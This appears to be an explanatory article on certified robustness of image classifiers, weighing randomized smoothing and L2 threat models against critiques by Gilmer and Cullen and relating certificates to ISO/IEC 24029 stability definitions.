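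Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with its treatment of clean accuracy. He thinks that whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks matters for security, and that designers should balance the two kinds of accuracy according to how the system will be used. In one such comparison in the paper, an adversarially trained network is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

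The same calculation works for smoothing. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels 85% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues labels 79% of clean images correctly and at least 74% of those attacked with a norm below 0.5. If q is the share of images under attack, smoothing produces more correct labels when

74q > 6(1 − q)

Smoothing is worthwhile only if more than 7.5% of images are attacked, a very high rate for most systems. But if an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to about one image in 1,200. The calculation includes only attacks smaller than the certified radius. Larger attacks would weaken the case for smoothing unless it also withstands them.

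### The case for Lp balls as a precise first test

The usual defence of the L2 threat model doesn't depend on realistic attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who popularised Lp limits meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Cohen and colleagues say that formal guarantees offer a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" in which a stronger attack defeats each new defence.

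Defences without proofs have been hard to evaluate. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposals that later work showed to be less robust than reported, and note that computing Lp robustness exactly is intractable in general. Smoothing largely solves this problem. No future attack can reduce the 49% certified accuracy from 2019, because it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius.

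A certified accuracy is guaranteed only if the proof applies to the reported number. For example, the certified accuracies in the papers on the Laplace-bridged method and CertMask are not proven as stated. Readers have to check the argument to find such errors, but that is better than waiting for a better attack to reveal them.

Gilmer and colleagues write that the best Lp defences do not seem to generalise to other threat models. Later experiments support this. Training against small L2 perturbations barely helped on corrupted ImageNet-100 photographs and gave weak protection against attacks that move pixels.

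Any reasonable set of harmless changes to an ordinary photograph includes very small pixel changes, so a classifier that fails under them can't be robust to the whole set. Passing the L2 ball test is therefore necessary for a safety claim about a system in use, but it is not sufficient.

### Ball size as a proxy for detectability

Cullen and colleagues are sceptical about certificates, yet they write that the size of the certified region can be considered "a reliable proxy" for how detectable an attack is and how much it costs the attacker. For detectability, they cite Gilmer and colleagues, who instead call Lp distance "a poor proxy for measuring what humans actually see" and give a one-pixel shift as an example.

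The experiments with observers support the claim that a larger norm makes detection more likely, but only within a single kind of attack. The norm is a poor guide to detectability when comparing different kinds of change. Cullen and colleagues concede later in their paper that the norm may not reflect how hard it is to detect a rotation or other geometric change.

They cite Gilmer and colleagues again for the view that larger certificates inherently lower the risk of attack, but that paper concludes that greater robustness has no clear relationship to security without certainty about what attackers can do. All else being equal, a larger radius does rule out more attacks. In smoothing, however, it usually requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

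Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates could help attackers by showing them where not to search. They advise giving only trusted users access to the radii. This may slow an attacker who can only submit images and read the answers, but one who has the model can compute the radii anyway. The guarantee inside R holds whether or not the radii are secret.

Their largest concern is "security theater", in which a company could neglect its other protections because it believes it has a guarantee. This is plausible, since words like "certified" suggest more than what is guaranteed, which is that the label stays constant within a small region. But they offer no evidence about how companies treat certificates, and they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. They acknowledge the opposing view that partial protection is better than none. Whether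 that holds in practice depends on how much a company relaxes its other measures once it has a certificate.

### What ISO/IEC standards ask for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in August 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a network has a given property. Its table of contents lists a section on the domain (roughly, the set of possible inputs), then stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability as separate properties, each with its own criterion.

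The ISO/IEC draft of part 3 defines stability as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". The definition does not include a norm or a radius, so anyone claiming that a system is stable has to specify the perturbations, based on what is known about the operating conditions.

A smoothing certificate meets the definition of stability for one image, at a stated confidence, when the specified perturbations are L2 changes smaller than R. The definition requires only that the output stay the same, so the constant classifier in Cullen and colleagues' example would be perfectly stable. A claim about errors also requires certified accuracy, which counts only correct labels, and evidence that disturbances in use stay within the specified set.

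Cullen and colleagues mention two broader frameworks, the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Under both, risk management means continuous monitoring across an organisation. A certified radius would be one input among many, and Cullen and colleagues leave open how an organisation should combine it with human checks and other screening.

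Published examples of such use are scarce. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that both used Lp limits to secure a real system and analysed the threats it faced. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues described research projects on certification as far from ready for deployment. They suggested that the field follow OpenDP, a shared code library for protecting personal data in statistics, whose developers check both the proofs and the programs. The same checks would matter for a certified classifier, because a correct theorem gives no protection if the deployed program differs from the one it describes.
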